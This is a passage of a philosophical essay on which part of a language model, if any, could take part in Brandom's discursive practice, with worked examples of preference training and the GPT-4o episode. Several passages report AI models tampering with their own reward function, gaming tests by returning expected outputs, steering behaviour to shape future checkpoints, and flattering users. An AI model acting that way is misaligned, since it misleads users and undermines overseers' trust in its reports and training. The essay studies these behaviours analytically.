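# Training process, weights or deployed instance: which part of a language model could take part in discursive practice

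## Discursive practice and the two ways a language model is corrected

Discursive practice is the social practice of making claims, giving reasons for them and asking others for theirs. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language on it in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his theory, a noise or a string of letters counts as a claim only within such a practice, where people hold one another to what they say and treat some of it as mistaken. Brandom often uses the example of a parrot that squawks "red" at red things. The parrot responds to them reliably but makes no claim, because it doesn't treat anything as following from "red" or conflicting with it.

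Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences that look like claims, and people correct them in two ways when the sentences are wrong. During training, scores for a model's answers change its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. After release the weights ordinarily stay fixed, and a user who objects to an answer changes only the text the model works from in that conversation. Anyone applying Brandom's theory to a language model therefore has to say which part of it, if any, is the participant that makes claims in discursive practice and answers for them.

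### Commitment, entitlement and scorekeeping

Brandom describes the practice in terms of two kinds of standing, commitment and entitlement. A commitment is what a speaker takes on by making a claim, including its consequences and the duty to defend it if challenged. An entitlement is the speaker's standing to make the claim, which a successful challenge removes. People often have one without the other, as when someone asserts a rumour with no grounds for it. Scorekeeping is tracking each speaker's commitments and entitlements as a conversation goes on. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), which applies Brandom's theory to language models, defines scorekeeping as a practice in which participants record and update each other's standing.

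*Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, by the philosopher John MacFarlane (2009), describes a simple version of the score. Each player keeps a list of every other player's commitments and puts a star beside those to which that player is entitled. When Tom says that boysenberries are red, Jill writes this on Tom's list. She thinks that whatever is red is coloured, so she also writes that boysenberries are coloured, although Tom never said so. If the list already says that boysenberries are blue, she stars neither "red" nor "blue", because she thinks the two are incompatible. If there is no such clash, and she thinks that being red counts in favour of being edible, then when she stars "red" she also stars "edible".

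Three relations between claims govern these entries. An inference preserves commitment if anyone committed to the premises counts as committed to the conclusion. It preserves entitlement if anyone entitled to the premises counts as entitled to the conclusion, until something defeats that entitlement. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. For Brandom, the content of a sentence lies in its place in this network of relations, and an assertion works like a function that takes the score before the claim and returns the score after it.

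Correction fits into the same scheme. Suppose Tom says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Jill lists the claim, adds its consequence "the Australian parliament sits in Sydney", and by default gives him a star for what he said. Then she objects that the capital is Canberra. In MacFarlane's summary of the rules, an appropriate challenge removes the default entitlement. Tom can regain it by asserting something that supports the claim, or by deferring to someone else, such as the teacher who told him. He can also disavow the claim. Jill then removes it from his list, along with anything listed only as a consequence of it, such as the claim about parliament. A claim that the disavowed one had been blocking may get its star back.

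There is no official score, so Jill's list for Tom depends on what she takes to follow from what, and another listener may keep a different one. Anyone can therefore keep a list for a chatbot, and users do something similar when they complain that an answer contradicts an earlier one. That is not enough to make the chatbot a participant, since someone could also keep a list for the parrot. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which examines language models through the work of Brandom, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and others, holds that scorekeeping requires reciprocal assessment and accountability. It describes present exchanges as lopsided because models generate candidate moves and humans determine what standing those moves have. This seems right about the parrot, but less obviously right about a chatbot that points out a contradiction between two things its user has said. Pointing out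 the contradiction at least resembles keeping score, and the theory alone cannot settle whether the chatbot is actually doing so.

MacFarlane also points out that the scoring rules penalise a speaker for having a commitment without an entitlement, regardless of how the speaker came to be in that state. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can vindicate it by saying that the apple is a Winesap and red, even if he never reasoned from the colour to the ripeness. MacFarlane intends this as a criticism, since Brandom wants the game to explain inference, yet the rules apply whether or not anyone actually infers anything. Applied to language models, the point means that a candidate does not fail the test merely because arithmetic produced its answers. But the score must still belong to something that is present when a claim is challenged.

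### External and internal sanctions

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom explains a community's norms by how its members treat performances in practice, as correct or incorrect. One way to treat a performance as incorrect is to punish it. Explicit rules alone cannot explain norms, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, and a further rule for applying the first raises the same problem. Regular behaviour alone cannot explain them either, because any stretch of behaviour fits some regularity, even if it includes mistakes, so regularity cannot distinguish the mistakes from correct performances.

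His example is an imaginary community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular kind of tree. In one version, the others beat anyone who enters without a leaf. The beating is an external sanction, a reward or punishment that an observer can describe without mentioning the norms of the practice. In another version, the offender loses the right to attend the weekly festival. This sanction is internal because it consists only in a change of standing within the practice. Going to the festival used to be proper for the offender and now is not, and nobody can describe that change without saying what the community permits.

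The offender may turn up at the festival anyway. The others will then treat that as a further offence, and may respond by beating him with sticks or by withdrawing another right. Brandom thinks the series need not end in a beating, and that a web of norms can hold together on sanctions that are all normative. Tom's loss of a star on Jill's list is a sanction of this kind. When she stops treating him as entitled to his claim about Sydney, he loses the right to rest other claims on it and she loses the right to pass it on with him as her authority, but he suffers no injury.

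Whether this account succeeds is in dispute. Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that it escapes neither the regress of rules nor the collapse into mere regularity. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, replies that a correct understanding of sanctions answers her. If punishing is only something that a community tends to do, then a mistake is whatever the community tends to punish, and the account has reduced norms to regularities. If the punishing must itself be appropriate, the account uses a norm to explain norms. Brandom can accept that second result, since he is wary of reducing norms to natural facts. The choice matters for machines because someone who thinks that blows and rewards can ground a norm will more readily see a system shaped by training signals as a participant than someone who thinks that only a change of standing can ground one.

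### Correction in training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on every connection between them. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the network takes some text and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

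In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network internet-scale text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. It has also not been corrected in any sense Brandom would recognise, because the algorithm fits the weights to the text whether the text is true or false. Developers next train the model on curated examples of prompts and responses. Then, in preference training, they use ratings of the model's answers to change its weights, which introduces the idea that an answer can be bad.

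This stage uses more answers than human raters can score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore train a reward model, another network that learns to score answers roughly as the raters would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls the result a proxy reward, since it stands in for the human preferences that developers actually care about. The language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a policy-gradient method changes the language model's weights to raise the average score. "Policy" is the field's word for a model considered as a way of choosing outputs. Developers may add a term that penalises the language model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

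These methods descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the algorithm's simplest form, which samples one answer from the model and then updates the model once based on that answer's score.

Ask a model for the capital of Australia, and suppose that it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.40, with no other answer possible. The network does not produce these probabilities directly. It first produces a raw number for each answer, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

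probability of an answer = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all answers

Only the difference between the logits matters, so let the logit of "Canberra" be 0. The logit of "Sydney" is then 0.405, because e^0.405 is 1.5, and 1.5 ÷ 2.5 is 0.60.

Now the algorithm samples "Sydney", and the answer receives a score of −1. REINFORCE changes each logit by

step size × score × slope of the log-probability of the sampled answer

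where the slope measures how fast that log-probability rises as the logit in question rises. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) gives the derivative of the softmax from which the slopes follow. For the sampled answer the slope is 1 minus its probability, here 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. For any other answer it is minus that answer's probability, here −0.40. With a step size of 1, the logit of "Sydney" moves by 1 × (−1) × 0.40 = −0.40, and the logit of "Canberra" by 1 × (−1) × (−0.40) = +0.40.

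| Answer | Probability before | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.40 | 0.005 | 0.403 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.597 |

After one penalty, "Sydney" has gone from the more probable answer to the less probable one. If the algorithm samples it again and it gets the same score, its probability drops to about 0.17. The algorithm uses the slope of the log probability because its aim is to raise the average score, which weights each answer by its probability. Sampling already applies that weighting, since more probable answers come up more often, so using the slope of the plain probability would apply it twice.

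All the probability "Sydney" loses goes to the right answer only because the example has just two possible answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses training with scores of +1 and −1 and finds that a penalty lowers the logit of the sampled token and raises the others in proportion to how likely they already were. Suppose "Sydney" starts at 0.60, "Canberra" at 0.30 and "Melbourne" at 0.10. After the same penalty, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both at about 0.44, and "Melbourne", which is also wrong, has risen to 0.12. The score doesn't indicate which alternative is correct or why the sampled answer was wrong.

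The example also changes the logits directly, whereas the network computes them afresh each time. Its last step multiplies a grid of weights by a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the text so far. As *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* stresses, the update changes those weights. It also changes the weights of earlier layers. The same weights serve every question, so penalizing one answer also affects others, more strongly where the network encodes the two questions in similar ways. Suppose the model is asked for Australia's largest city and gives "Sydney", the right answer, a probability of 0.90 and "Canberra" 0.10. If half of the shift in the logits carries over, the probability of "Sydney" falls to 0.86. Real training uses far smaller steps and averages them over many answers, which limits such damage but does not rule it out.

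How far the update reaches matters for the question of who or what participates. Once the weights have changed, the probability of "Sydney" is about 0.40 at the start of every later conversation, including conversations with people who never saw the mistake. In Brandom's terms the score is an external sanction, because it can be described completely with a number and a formula, without the words "claim", "reason" or "entitled". The raters were applying norms when they judged some answers better than others, and the reward model reflects their judgements, but only the number acts on the weights.

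### Correction in conversation

Now suppose the developers released the model without this update. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". The user objects that the capital is Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927, and asks again. This time the model very probably answers "Canberra", although its weights have not changed.

Researchers write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y when given the input x. Training changes θ, whereas the user's objection changes only x. The probability of "Sydney" is still 0.60 when the input is the question alone, but it may be 0.02 when the input also contains the first answer, the objection and the question again. Both figures come from the same function, since θ has not changed. Researchers usually call this in-context learning, meaning that the context alters the model's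 behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

The context is the text a model processes to produce the next token. It includes the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and, usually, some instructions from the company that runs the service. A mechanism called attention allows one part of this text to affect another. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can link "it" to "class" so that the network encodes the pronoun as referring to the class.

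How a language model processes text affects what a user's correction can do. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin explain that each token makes its own pass through the network, using the same weights. During that pass, each attention layer computes two vectors for the token: a key, which indexes the kind of information the token offers, and a value, which holds the information. The system stores both in the KV cache. When a later token comes through, the layer computes a query for it, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds in the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match.

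Beckmann and Butlin describe how a model completes the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the network combines the two into a representation of the basketball player and retrieves associated information from its weights. Attention then carries this information to "plays", and the model predicts "basketball". A user's correction works through the same mechanism. The words of the objection have their own keys and values, and when the model answers again, those values enter the computation and change the logits. The user's words have no separate channel, since text that the user types and text that the model generates pass through the same weights.

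A user's objection can affect much of a language model's later computation. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that they estimate is at most a twentieth the size of the largest systems, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier text into the prediction made at the 101st token (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about eight million. Some researchers even describe the effect of context as an implicit update of the weights.

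The traces depend on the text. The system can discard the stored keys and values and recompute them from the transcript, but in a new conversation the objection is no longer in the context, and the probability of "Sydney" returns to 0.60. Some products save notes about a user and insert them into later contexts, which carries text between conversations without changing the weights.

The user's objection has the form of the moves that Brandom's theory describes. It challenges a claim, names an incompatible one and gives a reason. Its proper effect is an internal sanction, the loss of an entitlement, and the user has certainly removed the star beside "Sydney" on their own list. It is harder to say whether anything on the machine's side had an entitlement to lose, and the answer depends on what one takes the other speaker to be.

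### The candidates

In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They argue that models trained further for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. The difficulty is that the sanctions must come from the agents the model interacts with. The raters who can affect the weights are not the people who talk to the released model, and users' objections leave the weights unchanged.

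The main candidates for the participant are these:

- The training process, meaning the whole run of answers, scores and updates, in which sanctions produce lasting change.
- The weights, which hold the result of that process and which every conversation with the model shares.
- The deployed instance, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- Nothing on the machine's side, so that the only participants are people.

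Other candidates closely resemble the instance. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. A thread in this sense is a whole conversation counted as one interlocutor, even if different models serve parts of it. Others propose the persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant, which a model can adopt across conversations. By contrast, the computational linguist David Schlangen denies that chatbots undertake commitments, arguing that a commitment must be able to have consequences for whoever breaks it. In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025), he considers the reply that a company can retrain a model that gives bad answers, and allows that this yields some accountability, "but only in aggregate".

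The question hardly comes up with a human speaker, because the same person, Tom, makes the claim about Sydney, answers Jill's objection, and is more careful the following week. A language model's weights keep the effect of past sanctions, but nothing the user says in the conversation changes them. The instance takes in the objection and replies to it, but has no later conversation in which to be more careful. The part that sanctions lastingly change therefore seems to be different from the part that answers the user.

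## The view that the training process is the participant

If a participant must be able to learn from its mistakes, so that correction changes how it talks from then on, the training process is a better candidate than any other part of a language model. When a child calls a dolphin a fish and her father tells her that it is a mammal, she talks about dolphins differently afterwards, even to people who never heard the mistake. Preference training has a similar effect. A single update made "Sydney" a less likely answer in every later conversation, whereas a user's objection to the released model affects only the conversation in which it occurs.

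The weights store the change, but a reason to prefer the training process is that only something that lasts through the update can have made the mistake, incurred the penalty and then done better. No single set of weights does this, because the update replaces the set that made the mistake with a different set that does better. The child lasts through her father's remark, and in the machine's case the obvious thing that lasts is the training process.

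This view can draw on two sources, although neither defends it: Wilfrid Sellars's account of how adults teach children to speak, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, which finds a normative side to preference training.

### Trainers and trainees

In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars, an American philosopher whose work inspired Brandom's, describes how a child learns to speak. The child begins by uttering noises that merely sound like words, and adults count them as words only "by courtesy and anticipation". Adults reinforce some of these utterances and discourage others until the child's speech fits the patterns of the language. Sellars calls the result pattern-governed behaviour. The pattern arises because reinforcement strengthens the tendency to behave that way, and the child need not intend the pattern or even know of it.

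*Language as Thought and as Communication* (Sellars, 1969) distinguishes two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do is a rule about how someone should act, while an ought-to-be is a rule about how things should stand, which people can use as a standard for criticism. In *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, O'Shea (2018) gives the example that English speakers ought to be disposed to respond to a red apple with "this red apple". A small child cannot follow this rule because she does not yet have the concepts in it. Her parents, however, can reason that children ought to respond to red apples in this way, and that they themselves ought to do whatever makes this likely. By obeying this ought-to-do, they bring the child to conform to the ought-to-be.

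Sellars thinks an utterance can be correct or incorrect without being a deliberate act. A person can decide to look in the next room but cannot decide to take it that a burglar is there. Saying "This is red" on seeing something red is also a response that the speaker does not decide on, but it can still be correct, much as it is correct to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved. This helps the case for the training process, because a rule can explain how trainees speak even if they have never grasped the rule.

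Sellars also cares more about what speakers avoid saying than about what they say. Someone who is prepared to say "It is raining and it is not raining", in earnest and when the weather matters, has not really said that it is not raining. Sellars therefore treats the rules behind such patterns of avoidance as constraints more than incentives. Penalties in preference training seem to act similarly, since they make some continuations rarer without specifying what should replace them.

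The rest of preference training fits his description fairly well. The people who rate a model's answers judge how it ought to answer, and the developers then update the weights to make such answers more likely. Some developers also publish documents that state their ought-to-be's. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) study several of these, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and gives examples of answers that do and don't comply.

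*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* describes the step from judgement to number. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and for each pair the developers train the reward model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

Here σ turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). If the reward model gives the preferred answer, "Canberra", a score of 1 and "Sydney" a score of 0, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The paper concludes that human feedback settles which of a model's sentences are correct, and that negative feedback acts as a sanction in Brandom's normative sense. If so, preference training is already a discursive practice with a participant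 on the machine's side, which the paper takes to be the model.

An obvious objection is that the score is an external sanction, since a formula describes it completely. The paper's reply draws on a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People inside a practice follow its norms, while an observer outside can describe the same conduct as a set of dispositions. A rating can therefore be a verdict to the person who gives it and a number to the engineer who uses it. This seems right about the raters, but it does not establish that anything in the machine is inside the practice. The paper also leaves open on what grounds a language model could count as a rational agent.

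### Whether a process can make claims

The training process contains many answers, but something within the process produces each one. Similarly, when a child calls a dolphin a fish, we attribute the claim to the child, not to the child's upbringing.

A defender could reply that "the training process" is only a clumsy name for the model as it exists throughout training, just as "the child" names someone who exists throughout her upbringing. This removes the oddity, but it leaves the raters and the reward model outside the participant. They should be outside it anyway, because a sanction needs someone to impose it and someone to incur it. A participant that included the raters would do both, which would make it more like a whole conversation than a speaker.

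The way raters treat the answers is a harder problem for this view. Suppose the model offers "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" in response to one prompt. A speaker who asserted all three would have contradicted herself, and a scorekeeper like Jill would withhold every star. The raters find no contradiction, because they treat the answers as candidates and pick the best. Nobody relies on "Sydney", asks the model to defend it, or records it as one of the model's commitments. The raters are closer to an editor choosing among drafts. The editor's choice can teach a writer a good deal, but a writer who submits three alternative drafts has not yet asserted the contents of any of them.

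Sellars's own account also counts against the view. He holds that a learner becomes a full member of the linguistic community only once he thinks about language as well as about things, and trains and criticises other speakers and even himself. Sellars denies that these abilities develop in a neat order, since the learner "gropes in all these dimensions simultaneously". A defender can use this to argue that a half-trained model deserves the courtesy parents extend to a toddler. Even so, full membership belongs to the speaker whom the training produces.

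*SpecEval* reports an ability that looks a little like the one Sellars describes. Ahmed and colleagues wrote 2,360 prompts to test whether 16 models behaved as published guidelines require, and they used language models as judges. In some of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged that its own answers breached OpenAI's guidelines. This is a modest kind of self-criticism, because the researchers had given it the guideline and asked for a verdict. In any case, the trained model did the judging after training had finished.

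A more general difficulty is that the training process is over once a company has released the model. A user who reads in the model's output that the capital of Australia is Sydney can ask for a reason, but any answer, good or bad, will come from something other than the training process.

### Reward as selection and reward as criticism

A child whose father tells her that dolphins are not fish can ask why. In standard preference training, by contrast, the score does not appear in the text the model processes, so the model has no opportunity to assess whether a penalty was fair.

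In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, makes a related argument against the assumption that a system trained with rewards will come to want rewards. He is chiefly concerned with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. He imagines training a machine by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as steering towards trash that is in view. Even if the machine later discovers that the button changes it, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, because the presses so far have strengthened computations about trash, not about the button. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

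If Turner is right, a score can shape a model that does not represent the score. Reward then works as selection, making some outputs more frequent and others less so. It would be criticism only if the speaker received it as a reason to think the answer mistaken, and could accept or dispute that reason.

A good reply is that human learning also involves selection. TurnTrout describes someone who enjoys a slice of pizza, and reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Sellars likewise denies that ordinary inference requires reflection on one's standing. In his example, Jones passes directly from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men", while Smith reasons that because he is entitled to the first sentence, he is entitled to the second. According to Sellars, only Jones is inferring one sentence from the other, and Smith is reasoning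 about his entitlements. If correction had to work through thoughts like Smith's, much of how people learn to speak would not count as correction.

The reply shows that selection can be part of learning a language, but not that it is enough. The child's habits change along with her understanding of remarks that she can question, whereas a model's penalties come without remarks. Sellars would also want more than reliable answers. As O'Shea explains, he requires a person who reports that an apple is red to know, at least implicitly, that her reports are reliable, while Brandom allows someone else to vouch for her. An update that makes "Canberra" more frequent makes the model more reliable about Australia, but does not by itself give it knowledge that it is reliable.

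### Models that reason about their own training

The argument so far assumes that a model in training knows nothing about what the scores do. That assumption is doubtful for language models, which have already learned from text about machine learning before anyone starts to reward them. Turner had argued that a system could not come to pursue reward early in training because it would not yet know about reward. In a later essay he withdrew that argument and accepted that training might strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

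Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a system that pursues its reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead the company's model Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The prediction is disputable, because a model that understood its situation could presumably get more reward by choosing whatever it expected the scoring to favour, and training would then strengthen that habit. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner, accepts his claims in a narrower form, and its title names capabilities researchers as people who do aim at reward. Sellars similarly describes trainers who have the standard in mind and trainees who may not.

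A model can think about training without thinking about reward. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour to account for its effect on future checkpoints (versions of the model saved later), and that in some cases they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

Such reasoning shows that a model can represent the connection between what it writes in training and how later models will behave. The model therefore sometimes has a representation of the update. This strengthens the view that the training process is the participant, because it connects the separate stages of training by more than the arithmetic of the update.

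The model's reasoning comes before the score and treats the coming update as an effect to bring about or prevent. This does not show that the model takes a penalty as a criticism. A driver who slows down for a speed camera may treat the fine the same way without agreeing that she was driving too fast. A model that describes later checkpoints as future versions of itself may also be wrong, or may be repeating language common in writing about AI.

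The model can also be wrong about what earns the reward. OpenAI gives the example of a safety test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may recognise the test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for always following instructions. After one period of reinforcement learning, this kind of reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

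When a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, TurnTrout points out that it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may also be imitating what people write about AI, or it may want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. The loose use comes closest to a concern with being correct, but even that is not the same as accepting that a particular answer was wrong.

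### The comparison with natural selection

Natural selection also shapes behaviour through success and failure. Sellars uses it as an analogy for pattern-governed behaviour, and his example is what he calls the "so-called language of bees". Nobody thinks a lineage of bees makes claims about where the flowers are and withdraws them when colonies starve. If preference training is the same kind of selection, only faster, then the training process is no more a speaker than the lineage is.

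Sellars would answer that trainers select on purpose. Raters judge how a model ought to answer, whereas nothing in natural selection judges how bees ought to dance. This difference blocks any direct inference from bees to preference training. It helps less with pretraining, in which nobody assesses the model's output. It is also unclear whether it applies to training in which language models rate one another's answers, which *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* describes as a discursive space with no humans present. Sellars's trainers have thoughts about how words function and how trainees ought to use them. If the rating model has no such thoughts, the only trainers are the people who set it up.

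Turner instead takes evolution to show that selecting for something need not produce a system that aims at it. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in spreading one's genes, but the animals it produced pursue food and mates. Trainers face the same risk with their ought-to-be's. They may want a working program and reward any program that passes the tests. The model may then learn to write code that just returns the outputs the tests expect. Turner calls this specification gaming and regards it as common in leading models. The trainers had a norm in mind and acted on it, but the model conformed to a different pattern.

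Selecting on purpose is not enough for participation either. Sheepdog breeders have firm opinions about how a sheepdog ought to behave and breed from the dogs that meet them, which improves the breed but does not make it a speaker. A child under training differs from the breed because she comes to make claims and to give and assess reasons. A language model may differ from the breed in the same way, but if so, the difference lies in what the model can do, and how it acquired that ability makes no further difference.

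Knowing about the selection would not change this. Two people who understand genetics may consider which traits they will pass on when they decide to have children. They are reasoning correctly about selection, but that does not mean natural selection has objected to anything they believe. The same is true of a model that acts with later checkpoints in mind. The raters' judgement of the answers would make preference training different, but the model does not receive that judgement.

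### Release, feedback and retraining

A defender can respond that the participant is the whole cycle in which a company releases a model, collects users' reactions and uses them to train the next version. This cycle is still running when users ask the model for reasons. It also partly meets Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that the agents a speaker interacts with be able to sanction it, because the users affect the weights.

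OpenAI ran such a cycle with GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT in spring 2025. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath an answer. According to OpenAI, its April 25 update added a reward signal based on these clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

OpenAI had warning signs before the launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style. Some of them found the model slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive a new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one. The results were good, and OpenAI launched the model. After users complained, it restored the earlier version, which took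 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination had done the damage. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen when a user presents a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

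| Share of clicks in the total score | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Once clicks account for more than 40 per cent of the total, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher.

The episode partly supports the enlarged view, since users' reactions helped change how the model spoke from then on. But the change was for the worse by OpenAI's own standards. Ahmed and colleagues quote the company's acknowledgement that its Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up can express pleasure as easily as a judgement that the answer was true. Users who gave one to a flattering answer were probably not reasoning, as Sellars's trainers do,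 about how ChatGPT ought to speak.

Bad feedback is a problem for anyone who holds that feedback settles what counts as correct. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* itself observes that if raters consistently marked down a model's ethical answers, the model would probably start to give unethical ones. On the paper's theory, it is hard to say why those answers would be incorrect. Similarly, flattery would have been correct for GPT-4o as long as the clicks favoured it, though OpenAI and the users who complained evidently thought otherwise.

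In their complaints, they could explain what was wrong with the answers, which they could not do with clicks. People at OpenAI considered the objection, accepted it and published an explanation. Under Brandom's theory, a participant who faces a challenge is expected to respond in these ways, and here human beings did so. The model played only a small part in its own correction, since OpenAI withdrew the new version and brought back an older one, whose weights held no trace of the episode.

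### Whether the correction reaches the one who erred

Faster retraining would make the cycle look more like a learner. The maker of a coding assistant might record which suggestions programmers accept and retrain the model on those records every few hours. A programmer who rejected a bad suggestion in the morning could then receive a better one in the afternoon. But the one who does better must be the one who erred. Speed cannot decide the matter, since people sometimes take years to act on a criticism.

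Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, reads "Sydney" and clicks the thumbs-down. Some months later the company releases a new model, trained partly on clicks like hers, and this model gives Ben the answer "Canberra". One might say that Ana has corrected a single speaker that persists from one model to the next. There is some continuity between models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though OpenAI describes its Model Spec as looking only up to three months ahead.

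That sort of influence can also occur between two separate speakers. A daughter who has studied her father's bankruptcy may run a business better than he did, even if he learned nothing from it. Ana's contribution is also small. She gives no reason with her click, training uses it only as part of an aggregate, and the new model might well have said "Canberra" without it. By contrast, when Jill objects to Tom's claim about Sydney, he can improve because he has understood what she said.

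An encyclopaedia is a closer parallel. If a reader writes in about an error and the error is gone from the next edition, people would say that she corrected the encyclopaedia. But if asked who considered her letter and who is responsible for the entry, they would name the editors.

The better answer to Ben also does not withdraw the earlier one. A speaker's commitment stays on a scorekeeper's list until the speaker disavows it, and nothing has disavowed "Sydney" to Ana or to anyone else who received that answer. Those who believed it may still believe it. A person who discovered that she had misinformed people could go back and tell them so, and they could reasonably expect her to. The company could also write to its users, but then the company would be the speaker taking back the claim.

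## The view that the weights are the participant

Once a company releases a model, the training process is over, but the weights remain. The penalties in training changed these weights, and every answer the model gives depends on them. They also persist after any conversation ends, much as Tom does after his argument with Jill about the Australian capital.

People already talk as if the model were the speaker. When they say that GPT-4o was a flatterer, they mean the model everyone was using, not one conversation with it. If the model is the speaker, it seems natural to keep a single list of commitments for each model and hold the model to it.

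### How developers treat a named model

Developers also treat the model as one thing. OpenAI tested its April version of GPT-4o and, after users complained, withdrew it for everyone. Treating a model this way doesn't require it to be a speaker, since a car maker also tests each model it sells and recalls every car of that model if the brakes fail.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Among its reasons are that each Claude model has "a unique character" that some users value and, most speculatively, that models may have morally significant preferences or experiences. Anthropic also promises to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not commit to acting on them.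 In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement. It also requested a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic then drew up a procedure and published a trial support page. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

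Asking a model what it prefers treats it much more like a participant than a recall does. But Anthropic interviews the model in one or more special sessions, so it records what the model says in those conversations. If Sonnet 3.6 had asked for one thing in the first session and the opposite in the second, Anthropic would have had to choose between the requests or report how often each came up. Those frequencies would describe the dispositions in the weights without identifying a position the model had taken.

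Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* praises the commitments as a precedent, but finds the case for preservation as a direct benefit "weaker and more philosophically fraught" than it first seems. Weights on a disk don't answer anyone, which is a problem for the view that they take part in discursive practice. A sleeping person doesn't answer anyone either, but when Tom wakes up, Jill can remind him of what he said about Sydney, and he may remember saying it. If Anthropic brought Opus 3 back, the model would have no record of what it had told its users unless someone supplied the transcripts.

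### Chalmers's three objections

Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that users talk to the model, by which he means the abstract function that an architecture and a set of weights define. The first, as Beckmann and Butlin report it, is that such a function need not exist anywhere in the world. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a blog post on Chalmers's paper, makes the same point about the weights, which are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware uses them.

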